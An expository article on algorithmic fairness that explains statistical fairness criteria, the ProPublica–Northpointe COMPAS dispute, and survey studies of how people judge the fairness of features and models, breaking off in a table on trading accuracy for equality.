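# Statistical fairness and perceived fairness: why people accept accurate automated decisions as fair, and when they do not

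## What do statistical fairness and perceived fairness each measure?

Banks, courts, employers and welfare offices use computer models to predict how people will behave, such as whether a borrower will repay, a defendant will commit another crime, or an applicant will do well in the job. Research on algorithmic fairness asks when decisions based on such predictions are fair. Computer scientists and statisticians mostly compare a model's predictions with what later happened and look for differences between groups, such as men and women or black and white defendants. They test whether the model meets a *statistical fairness criterion*, a condition on the predictions that anyone with the data can check by comparing numbers across groups. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers measure *perceived fairness* by describing a decision to members of the public and recording how fair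 they say it is.

A model can do well on statistical fairness and badly on perceived fairness, or the reverse. This is largely because many lay people care a great deal about *accuracy*, the share of cases that a model predicts correctly, and none of the common statistical criteria measures it directly.

### From features to a decision

A *feature* is a piece of information about a person that a model uses to make predictions, such as a loan applicant's income, age or credit history. Developers fit the model to past cases whose outcomes they know, and the model then gives each new applicant a *risk score*, usually an estimate of how likely the outcome is. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that a model cannot distinguish between two people with identical features. If 30 of every 100 people with a certain set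 of features go on to default, the best available score for each of them is 30%, even though each one will either default or not. So a model can be as good as its features allow and still be wrong about many individuals.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. The bank refuses everyone whose score is at or above it and lends to the rest. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) works out where the threshold should lie when a court decides whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial. Let $r$ be the probability that the defendant will commit a violent crime if released, $b$ the value of preventing that crime, and $c$ the cost of detention. Detention has an expected value of $rb - c$ and release has a value of zero, so detention is worthwhile when $r \geq c/b$. A judge who thinks that preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention should detain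 at a risk of 50%; a judge who thinks it is worth four times the cost should detain at 25%. Data cannot settle which judge is right. A lower threshold detains more people who would have committed a violent crime, but also more who would not have.

Researchers call a person "positive" if they have the predicted outcome, even when that outcome is unwelcome. The model flags anyone it scores at or above the threshold. A false positive is someone the model flags who does not have the outcome, and a false negative is someone who has the outcome but whom the model does not flag.

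### Four criteria

$Y=1$ means that a person has the outcome, and $Y=0$ means that they do not. $S$ is the person's risk score, $D=1$ means that the model flags them, and $G$ is their group, $A$ or $B$. The vertical bar means "among people with".

*Calibration* means that people given the same risk score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group, and as often as the score indicates:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B) = s$$

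Some researchers require only the first equality, which is a weak condition. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this with a contrived example that inverts every true risk, so that a 10% risk gets a score of 90%. People with the same score still have the outcome equally often in both groups, but the scores are useless. Even scores that meet the full definition can still be used to discriminate. A bank that wants to refuse black applicants can score people by postcode alone and ignore their income and credit history. If black and white residents of each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy black applicants who live in poor districts.

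*Equal predictive value* applies to the flag instead of the score. Among the people whom the model flags, the same share must have the outcome in each group:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=A) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=B)$$

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses "predictive parity" to mean that flagged people have the same average risk in each group. She points out that a calibrated score can fail this test, because a flag covers everyone above the threshold. If most flagged members of one group are just above the threshold and those of the other are far above it, the first group's flagged members have a lower average risk.

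*Equal error rates* start from the outcome and look back at the prediction. The *false positive rate* is the share wrongly flagged among people who do not have the outcome, and the *false negative rate* is the share missed among people who do. Both must be the same in each group:

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=0, G=A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid Y=0, G=B)$$
$$\Pr(D=0 \mid Y=1, G=A) = \Pr(D=0 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named this pair equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They also proposed a looser requirement, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the good outcome. In lending, borrowers who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in each group, but the chance for those who would default may differ between groups.

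*Demographic parity* means that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate, or, what comes to the same thing, that the model flags the same share of each:

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid G=B)$$

This formula does not include $Y$, so it does not depend on whether any prediction was right. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the same percentage of each group is accepted. They add that a perfect predictor would violate it whenever the groups default at different rates. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

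### Why the criteria collide

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome is true. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and a model treats them evenly in two respects. It finds 60% of the true cases in each group, and 75% of the people it flags in each group are true cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
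| People who do not | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, and have the outcome | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, and do not have it | 100 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 88% |

Among people who will never have the outcome, the model is four times as likely to flag those in group A as those in group B. Accuracy also differs, because the model classifies 700 people correctly in group A (300 flagged and 400 not flagged) and 880 in group B (120 flagged and 760 not flagged). Demographic parity fails too, since the model flags 40% of group A and 16% of group B.

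None of this comes from a quirk in the numbers. Chouldechova gives the relation that forces it. With $p$ for the base rate, PPV for the predictive value of a flag, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The model correctly flags a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of the people with the outcome. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, which here means one wrong flag for every three correct ones. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people without the outcome. This is $1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 = 20\%$ for group A and $\tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 = 5\%$ for group B. The first factor is the ratio of people with the outcome to people without it, which depends only on the base rate. If predictive value and the false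 negative rate are the same in both groups, only this factor can vary.

A designer can close the gap in false positive rates, but only by changing how often flags are right or how many true cases the model finds. Suppose group A's false positive rate must fall to 5%. If 75% of flags must still be right, the model can flag only 100 people in group A, 75 of them correctly, and it finds 15% of the true cases instead of 60%. If it must still find 60%, then 92% of its flags in group A must be right, which requires a better model. The designer could easily raise group B's false positive rate to 20% instead, but then only 43% of flags in group B would be right, making a flag less reliable there than in group A. The formula allows an exception for a model that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.

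Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result that applies to the scores themselves, without a threshold. They require that scores be calibrated within each group, that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction, and they can hold approximately only if one of those two cases approximately holds. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so the same limit applies to judges rating defendants by hand.

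Corbett-Davies and Goel go further, concluding that a group's high false positive rate cannot by itself show discrimination. The group may face a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or it may only have a higher base rate. If everyone faces the same threshold of true risk, the group with the higher base rate will usually have more people above it, and some of those will turn out not to have the outcome. Its false positive rate is then higher even though the decision-maker held everyone to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel care about whether people right at the threshold get the same treatment in both groups. Error rates are a poor measure of this because they average over everybody, including the many people far from the threshold, a problem economists call *infra-marginality*.

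In one hypothetical, police start arresting large numbers of black people for minor drug offences, and judges release them all because their risk of violence is low. The false positive rate for black defendants then falls because these arrests enlarge its denominator, even though nobody is better off.

Secondary accounts can also get the denominator wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, for instance, defines the false positive rate as a share of the people *predicted* to have the trait. That quantity is one minus the predictive value, and it is 25% for both groups in the table (100 of 400 and 40 of 160), so the disparity disappears. The false positive rate is a share of the people who do not have the outcome, and the dispute makes sense only with that denominator.

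### The COMPAS dispute

Two of these criteria came into public conflict in 2016 over COMPAS, a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe sold to courts and prisons. The scores draw on 137 questions, none about race, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. For *Machine Bias*, reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

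ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a COMPAS score of 5 or higher, on a scale of 1 to 10, as a prediction of reoffending. Northpointe labels these scores "medium" and "high". Of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had such a score, a false positive rate of 45%. Among white defendants who did not reoffend, the rate was 23% (349 of 1,488). White defendants who did reoffend were more likely to have had a low score than black defendants who did (48% compared with 28%). The reporters concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

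Northpointe replied that the right test was predictive value, the share of defendants flagged as higher risk who reoffended, rather than error rates, and that its scores passed. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides calculated correctly. Chouldechova found that 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the same data reoffended overall. With base rates that far apart, a tool with roughly equal predictive values must have unequal error rates, and she found the imbalance at every cutoff she tried. Overall accuracy, calculated from ProPublica's counts, was about 64% for black defendants and 67% for white defendants, but it played little part in the dispute.

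Readers could easily misunderstand the accusation, because the table in the original article has a row labelled "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", with 23.5% for white and 44.9% for black defendants. These figures look like shares of the people labelled higher risk, but those shares are actually 41% for white and 37% for black defendants, which reverses the disparity.

The reporters also mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in their two-year sample, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed. Correcting the error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values. It barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that started the argument remains.

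A deeper problem is that the base rates count arrests, and police arrest black and white people who commit the same offence at different rates, especially for minor drug crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and recommend predicting violent offences, where they think the distortion is smaller. A gap remains for violent crime in Broward County, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants are rearrested. Starting from a common risk threshold of 25%, they find that the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to jail white defendants above about 17% and black defendants above about 31%. A court would then jail some white defendants while releasing black defendants of higher risk. They conclude that equal error rates are a poor goal. Someone who thinks the higher arrest rate is itself a result of unjust policing need not accept this conclusion, and philosophers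 have defended several of the competing criteria.

### How researchers measure perceived fairness

Research on perceived fairness is older than the argument about algorithms and comes largely from the study of workplaces and courtrooms. Researchers distinguish between the fairness of who gets what (*distributive fairness*) and the fairness of how someone reached the decision (*procedural fairness*). *Justice Lecture Notes 4* (2024), teaching notes from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), illustrates the difference with a job at a temp agency. You and a friend both apply, and your friend gets the job even though you think you are better qualified, so you object to the outcome. If you then learn that the woman who did the hiring is your friend's aunt and bent the rules for a relative, you can also object to the procedure, and you could do so whoever had got the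 job.

In 1975, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued from studies of legal disputes that people accept a procedure as fair when they can present their case and perhaps influence the result. In 1980, Gerald Leventhal expanded this into a list of rules, which the handbook chapter *Organizational Justice* summarises. A fair procedure is consistent, treating people alike from one case to the next. It suppresses bias, which *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) describes as acting without self-interest. It is accurate, meaning it relies on correct information, and correctable, meaning people can appeal mistakes. It is also ethical, and it is representative, meaning it takes account of the concerns of the people it affects.

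Leventhal's accuracy rule is closely related to statistical accuracy, but the two differ. His rule concerns the information used to make a decision, whereas a model's accuracy is the share of its predictions that come true. A model given correct information can still predict badly. None of Leventhal's rules involves comparing error rates between groups. Consistency comes closest, but a single threshold applied to everyone satisfies it and still produces the unequal error rates in the table above.

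To measure how fair people think an algorithm is, researchers usually ask them to read a *vignette*, a short description of a case. A participant might read that a computer refused a man a loan based on his credit history, and then rate the decision's fairness from 1 to 7. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read versions that differ in one detail, such as whether a computer or a bank employee made the decision. If the average ratings differ, the researchers can attribute the difference to that detail.

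Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies of perceived fairness, with more than 25,000 observations in total. Seven studies used a single question on a 5-point or 7-point scale. Sixteen adapted questionnaires that psychologists had written for human decision-makers, and three inferred fairness from which of two algorithms people preferred. At the time, nobody had validated a scale for judging algorithms. The studies also defined procedural fairness differently. Computer scientists often limited it to the choice of features, while social scientists also included factors such as consistency and the possibility of appeal. Some studies added other dimensions, such as informational fairness, which concerns whether people get an explanation.

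These differences make the ratings hard to compare. People who answer "5 out of 7" may be judging the outcome in one study and the data in another. Self-interest can also affect ratings. Starke and colleagues cite two studies in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when its decision favoured them. The samples are also narrow, with 23 of the 39 studies conducted in the United States. More recent work has begun to look elsewhere. In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) gave Bangladeshi university students scenarios about ride-sharing, beauty filters, advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. Ratings also record only what people say about a case described on paper, and neither a high rating nor passing a statistical criterion establishes that a decision was fair.

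### Comparing groups, or asking whether the decision was right

The statistical criteria compare one group with another. Hardt and colleagues describe their criterion as "oblivious", meaning that it depends only on the predictions, the outcomes and the group labels. So two models can get identical results even if one relies on credit history and the other on something most people would find outrageous. A worthless model can also pass. Hardt and colleagues note that flagging everybody satisfies equal error rates, since the false positive rate is then 100% in every group. It also satisfies demographic parity.

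Participants in a vignette study often read about only one applicant or defendant, so they have no groups to compare and the natural question is whether the decision was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a comparative complaint, that someone else got better treatment, from a non-comparative complaint, that a person got worse treatment than he or she was due. In the worked example, a person the model wrongly flagged can make the non-comparative complaint just as well in group B, where the false positive rate is 5%, as in group A.

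ProPublica's article made both complaints. Before giving any percentages, it told the story of Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter and received a risk score of 8, and Vernon Prater, a white man with armed robbery convictions who had shoplifted some tools and received a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft. The two cases illustrate a racial disparity, but they shock because both predictions were wrong. The reporters thought risk scores could make justice fairer if someone could "make sure the computer gets it right". In one interview study that Starke and colleagues review, participants went further and argued that algorithms are impartial by definition and can differ only in accuracy. On that view, a gap in false positive rates between two groups is at most a sign that the model needs to predict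 better.

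## Do people think information is fair to use when it makes predictions more accurate?

Interviewees who say that algorithms can differ only in accuracy may be unusual, so researchers have used larger surveys to look for a link between accuracy and perceived fairness. Most of these surveys ask about one feature at a time, such as whether it is fair for a court to use a defendant's age or for a bank to use an applicant's education. The researchers then check how the answers vary with what respondents are told or believe about how well the feature predicts the outcome.

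### Telling people that a feature raises accuracy

*The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 100 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each of nine features from ProPublica's COMPAS data, respondents were asked whether it is fair to use the information to estimate someone's risk of reoffending, whether it would be fair if it made the estimate more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made black people more likely than white people to get a high risk assessment. The table gives the share who answered "fair".

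| Feature | Fair in itself | Fair if it raises accuracy | Fair if it raises racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Misdemeanour or felony | 85% | 91% | 69% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 71% | 53% |
| Other juvenile offences | 63% | 69% | 52% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
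| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

Only a minority of people supported using age or gender to make predictions, but a majority did if it made the predictions more accurate. Support for using race doubled under the same condition, though most people still objected. If using a feature would increase racial disparity, support fell by 11 to 16 percentage points for seven of the nine features, but every feature that had majority support kept it. No question combined the two conditions, so we don't know from this survey what people think of a feature that increases both accuracy and disparity. Courts are likely to face that case when base rates differ.

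Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), put similar questions to 200 workers for each of two tasks. One was again predicting reoffending, and the other was predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police was carrying an illegal weapon. The results were similar, and very liberal respondents lowered their judgments of a feature's fairness more than very conservative ones did when the feature increased disparity. But the researchers discarded the few respondents (under 5%) who called a feature fair at first and unfair if it raised accuracy, or unfair at first and fair if it raised disparity. The remaining respondents could therefore only shift towards "fair" when accuracy rose and towards "unfair" when disparity rose. The 2016 survey is better evidence of the direction of these effects because it kept the respondents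 who moved the other way.

Both papers also ask what happens if a developer leaves out the features people dislike. They define the "process fairness" of a model as the share of respondents who accept every feature it uses:

$$\text{process fairness}(F) = \frac{\left|\bigcap_{f \in F} U_f\right|}{|U|}$$

Here $F$ is the model's set of features, $U$ is everyone in the survey and $U_f$ is the people who consider feature $f$ fair. A respondent counts against the model if they object to even one of its features. In 2016 the researchers trained a model on each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine features. The most accurate model classified 68% of defendants correctly, but only 12% of respondents accepted all its features. That figure rose to 34% when the researchers also counted people who would accept a feature because it improves accuracy. A model that used only the number of prior offences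 was 63% accurate, and 95% of respondents approved of it. In the 2018 analysis, adding age improved predictions sharply, but many respondents thought it unfair.

### Eight properties of a feature

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed that people's judgments of whether a feature is fair to use depend on how they perceive eight of its properties. They surveyed 196 Mechanical Turk workers and 380 people from a panel that roughly matched the American population. Respondents were told that judges in Broward County used a computer program to help with bail decisions. For each of ten features from the COMPAS questionnaire, respondents rated on a 7-point scale how much they agreed that the feature was fair to use, and how much they agreed with a statement about each of the feature's properties.

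The ten features were more varied than those in ProPublica's data and included personality, the criminal records of friends and family, and the quality of a defendant's social life. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 21% thought it fair to use education and behaviour at school. A majority called five of the ten unfair, although none of them was race or gender.

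The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of a person's ratings of the properties to estimate the odds that the person will call the feature fair. The weights are easiest to read as odds ratios, the factor by which the odds change for each extra point of agreement with a statement.

| Property the respondent sees in the feature | Odds ratio for "fair" |
|---|---|
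| It is relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| It can cause the person to breach bail | 1.29 |
| Someone can assess it reliably | 1.27 |
| A person can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| It is private | 0.95 |
| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |
| Using it can harm groups that the law protects | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Membership of such a group can cause it | 1.03 (not significant) |

If someone is equally likely to call a feature fair or unfair, agreeing one point more strongly that it is relevant raises the chance that they call it fair from 50% to about 71%. Agreeing one point more strongly that it is reliable raises that chance only to about 56%. Relevance was also the most common reason in a pilot survey where people chose reasons for their judgments from a list, appearing in 74% of responses.

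The researchers repeatedly fitted the formula to half of the ratings and tested it on the other half. It predicted 88% of the verdicts in the Mechanical Turk sample and 87% in the panel. Guessing "fair" every time would have been right for about 57% of the Turk verdicts. Since one set of weights worked for most respondents, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mainly about which properties a feature has. Respondents disagreed especially about causes, such as whether belonging to a protected group leads people to have certain friends or live in certain places. The researchers found this encouraging because better data might settle such disputes.

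The two properties closest to discrimination had no significant effect, but this does not mean that people are indifferent to discrimination. The list contained no protected characteristic such as race, and in the 2016 survey, just telling respondents that a feature would increase racial disparity lowered approval.

### Albach and Wright's six domains

All of this evidence came from criminal justice. Albach and Wright (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, extended the eight-property survey to other decisions, and Albach's (2021) master's thesis of the same title sets out the work in full. Between November 2019 and June 2020 they surveyed 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers, spread over several surveys. The decisions were:

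- whether to release a defendant on bail
- whether child protective services should investigate a tip
- which hospital patients should get extra care to prevent readmission
- what an insurance customer should pay
- whether to grant a loan
- whether someone is eligible for unemployment aid

Each domain had eight or ten features, 56 in all. In the first main survey, each of the 485 respondents saw one domain. They rated how fair it was to use each feature, from "very unfair" to "very fair", and how much they agreed that the feature had each of the eight properties. Respondents were randomly assigned to answer either the fairness questions or the property questions first.

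To measure agreement, Albach sorted the fairness ratings into unfair, neutral and fair, and calculated

$$\text{consensus} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 3}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of respondents in each category. The result is 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if the three categories are equally common. Only 10 of the 56 features scored above 0.5, five of them in lending, and 30 scored below 0.3. People agreed most about using a loan applicant's income (0.90) and least about using an unemployed person's reasons, other than income, for wanting a job (0.04). The scale is a demanding one, though. To reach 0.5, somewhere between 76% and 84% of respondents must be on the same side, depending on how the rest divide, so a feature with "low consensus" may still have a clear majority for or against it.

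Discussion resolves only some of the disagreement about which features are fair to use. In an earlier experiment that Albach describes, people discussed features in groups of three before voting again. Some changed their minds, but several borderline features remained in dispute.

The property ratings again predicted the verdicts well. With neutral answers excluded, a formula fitted to all six domains predicted 82.0% of verdicts correctly. Accuracy for formulas fitted to each domain separately ranged from 77.7% for unemployment aid to 87.6% for loans. Albach also fitted the formula in one domain and tested it in the other five, and average accuracy stayed between about 79% and 82%. A formula fitted only to opinions about bail could therefore predict opinions about insurance or hospital care. In the bail domain, accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 90.5% in the equivalent analysis by Grgić-Hlača's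 team. Albach got 90.9% when she ran her own code on that team's data, so the gap probably reflects noisier answers rather than a difference in method.

### What did respondents mean by "relevant"?

Albach also tested the properties separately. Surprisingly, relevance alone often predicted verdicts as well as all eight properties together, and in most domains it predicted them better than any combination of the other seven. Several of the others alone barely improved on always guessing the more common answer. The same was true of the original 2018 data.

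However, respondents might mean different things by "relevant". One might call income relevant to a loan because it helps predict who will repay. Another might mean only that the bank is entitled to consider it, which is close to saying that it is fair. If most respondents meant the latter, we would learn almost nothing from the finding, because the researchers would be using something close to a fairness judgment to predict fairness judgments.

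Albach and Wright ran two more surveys to find out whether respondents had taken "relevant" to mean "predictive" or "fair". In one, which had 585 respondents, they replaced the statement about relevance with one saying that using the feature would make the decisions more accurate. Respondents' answers should predict their fairness judgments about as well as before if "relevant" had meant "predictive", and less well if it had meant "fair".

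In every domain except hospital care, the formula with all eight properties predicted verdicts less well than it had in the first survey, which suggests that some people had read "relevant" as "fair". But in most cases the accuracy statement alone still predicted verdicts better than any combination of the other seven properties, and it usually had the largest weight in the full formula.

In the other survey, 592 respondents rated only the remaining seven properties, in case the question about relevance had drawn attention away from them. Without that question, reliability and causing the outcome gained weight, but the seven properties together predicted fairness judgments hardly any better than before.

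Albach concludes that whether people find a feature fair depends mainly on whether they think it makes decisions more accurate. She also warns that removing unpopular features to make a model fairer usually lowers its accuracy, so the model may seem less fair if people care about accuracy. This is a reasonable worry, but the surveys do not test it, because respondents judged individual features and never rated a whole model.

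### How much of the verdict does accuracy explain?

The first difficulty is that these are correlations. Each person rated both fairness and accuracy in one sitting, and their views on fairness could have influenced their accuracy ratings. Someone offended that a court would consider a defendant's neighbourhood may be reluctant to admit that it predicts anything. Varying the order of the questions does not rule this out, because people may hold both opinions before the survey starts.

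The 2016 survey asked respondents to suppose that a feature improved accuracy. Approval rose for eight of the nine features, so accuracy probably does have some influence of its own, although each person answered all three questions and the contrast between them may have hinted at the expected answer. But the same results are evidence against the view that beliefs about accuracy explain most of the differences between features. If they did, supposing that every feature raised accuracy should have brought the approval figures much closer together. Before accuracy was mentioned, approval ran from 21% for race to 95% for prior offences, a spread of 74 points. Under the supposition, it still ran from 42% to 93%, a spread of 51 points, or about two thirds of the original. Some of the remaining spread may exist because the question did not say *how much* more accurate the estimate would become,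 and people may have imagined a large gain from prior offences and a small one from race.

People also cite a range of considerations when they explain their verdicts. In a pilot survey, 425 respondents chose reasons for their verdicts from the eight properties, and at least 30% picked each property in every domain. Albach thinks this is compatible with her result, because respondents could choose more than one reason and may have cited privacy or reliability mostly alongside relevance. If so, relevance would be the best single predictor of a verdict but not the only thing people consider.

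The accuracy statement also measures *perceived* accuracy. Nobody told the respondents how much a feature improves predictions of outcomes such as loan default, and they may easily be wrong about it. At most, the correlation shows that people approve of features they believe are predictive.

In Albach and Wright's surveys, 68% of respondents were white and 59% were men, so Albach repeated the analysis once without white respondents and once without men. The results were much the same in four of the six domains. In hospital care, when white respondents were excluded, neither relevance nor accuracy had a significant weight in the full formula. The best single predictor in the survey with the accuracy statement was then whether the feature could cause the outcome. In insurance, when men were excluded, the accuracy statement was no longer as good a predictor as relevance had been in the first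 survey.

The surveys are too small to show whether those exceptions are real. Each had fewer than 100 people per domain, so removing white respondents leaves roughly 30, and removing men leaves about 40. Real effects can easily fail to reach significance in groups that small, and an analyst who checks two subgroups in six domains should expect one or two odd results by chance. But the exceptions could also reflect real differences in opinion. A black patient, for instance, might have good reason to ask *why* a feature predicts readmission and not just whether it does.

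People's politics may matter more than their race or gender in how fair they think it is to use a piece of information. A later version of *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) reports a December 2021 survey of 329 Americans about which features are fair to use in bail decisions. Average fairness ratings were about 0.24 points higher for each step from "very liberal" towards "very conservative" on a 5-point scale, a difference of nearly one point out of seven between the extremes. The political gap was widest for juvenile records. People who had attended a bail hearing also rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than others did. All the political groups ranked the features in nearly the same order, with charges and prior offences at the top and race at the bottom. Conservatives and liberals therefore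 seem to agree on which features are fairer to use, but to differ in how readily they accept any of them.

### Showing people the data

Another way to study beliefs about accuracy is to show people the evidence. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) recruited 80 Americans and analysed the answers of 75. Participants explored data on reoffending and on loans, and decided whether an algorithm should use each feature. Some saw the data as a written summary and others as a scatterplot. Within each format, half could see who had actually reoffended or failed to repay.

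The researchers deliberately included some useless features, such as a defendant's height and a borrower's weight, and participants mostly rejected them. This fits the idea that people want a feature to have some bearing on the outcome. For the other features, participants' judgments depended partly on how the information was presented. They were more willing to include prior convictions or the size of a loan after reading a summary than after seeing a scatterplot, but more willing to include age after seeing the scatterplot.

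Showing participants the outcomes had no effect in the loan scenario and made them less willing to include features in the reoffending scenario. But this was a poor test of whether evidence of a feature's predictive value makes people more willing to include it. The display never stated how much a feature improved predictions, so participants had to work it out for themselves, and some of those who saw scatterplots with outcomes complained that they could not read them. The data also let participants compare defendants by race and sex, so anyone looking for predictive value would also have seen group differences. In the loan data, the researchers made up the borrowers' ages by rescaling incomes, because the original records had none. The fall in approval in the reoffending scenario could therefore reflect weak predictions, visible disparities or confusion, which van Berkel and colleagues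 did not vary separately.

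## Which group statistics do people prefer when results differ by group?

Developers eventually have to choose between whole models that do better for one group than for another, and ratings of single features don't capture that choice. When base rates differ, no realistic model can close every gap, so someone has to decide which gaps to accept. Several research teams have asked members of the public to make this choice. Respondents favoured demographic parity in one experiment, equal false positive rates in another, and a model that was openly less accurate for one race in a third. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the teams showed their respondents.

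### Choosing between equally accurate models

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause tried to infer people's fairness criterion from a series of choices. They asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers about algorithms that predict crime and 100 about algorithms that predict skin cancer. Each screen showed the race, sex and actual outcome of ten imaginary people, along with two algorithms' predictions for them. Workers picked the algorithm that seemed more discriminatory and explained why, for up to 20 pairs. The two algorithms in each pair were equally accurate overall.

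The researchers considered four criteria: demographic parity, equal accuracy in each group, equal predictive value and equal false negative rates. For each one, they measured how unequally an algorithm treated the groups:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{G} \frac{b_G^2}{\mu^2} - 1\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of groups, $b_G$ is group $G$'s value on the criterion, such as the share of the group that the algorithm flags, and $\mu$ is the average of these values. If an algorithm flags 60% of one group and 20% of another, the average is 40% and the index is $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1.5^2+0.5^2}{2}-1\right) = 0.125$. If it flags 40% of both, the index is zero.

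Srivastava and colleagues assumed that a person who holds a criterion will usually, but not always, pick the algorithm that is more unequal by that criterion. They gave each criterion a starting probability of 25% and updated it after every answer. A program chose each new pair of algorithms to distinguish between the criteria quickly, because randomly chosen pairs needed at least 600 rounds to do so in simulations. The researchers matched a worker to a criterion if its probability rose above 80%.

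| Criterion | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal predictive value | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No match | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had registered different predictions in advance. They expected most people to want equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

The two algorithms in each pair were equally accurate, so the experiment cannot show whether the public cares more about equal outcomes than about correct predictions. It shows only which differences people notice when accuracy is equal. Demographic parity is also by far the easiest of the four criteria to check, because it doesn't require comparing predictions with what really happened. One worker whom the program matched with demographic parity complained that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", but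 that prediction would be correct if only black females did reoffend. The other three criteria require some arithmetic, and dividing ten people by race and sex leaves only two or three in each group on average.

Srivastava and colleagues also ran a small version with a menu that showed the figures for every criterion, to make the arithmetic easier. For crime, the choices of 17 of 20 people still matched demographic parity. For cancer, only 9 of 20 did, which the researchers call a majority although it is less than half. In another version, with 50 people per scenario, they removed demographic parity and added equal false positive rates and one other criterion. About half of the respondents then made choices that matched none of the criteria. The most common match was equal false positive rates for crime (32%) and equal accuracy for cancer (28%), roughly as the researchers had predicted.

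In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020), respondents compared models for bail decisions that were equal for white and African-American defendants on one measure but unequal on another. A slim majority preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy or demographic parity, and a substantial minority preferred the opposite. When people had to give up one kind of equality to get another, no option had support close to the 80% for demographic parity. Even when most respondents considered a model fair and unbiased, they did not agree that it was preferable to a human judge.

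Equal accuracy across groups is a form of parity, so someone who prefers equal false positive rates to it may still want a model to be as accurate as possible overall.

### Paying for equality with accuracy

Srivastava and colleagues tested that preference separately, in a short survey with three imaginary algorithms. They asked which one was morally more desirable.

| Algorithm | Women | Men | Overall accuracy |
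|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 89% | 99% | 94% |
| In between | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

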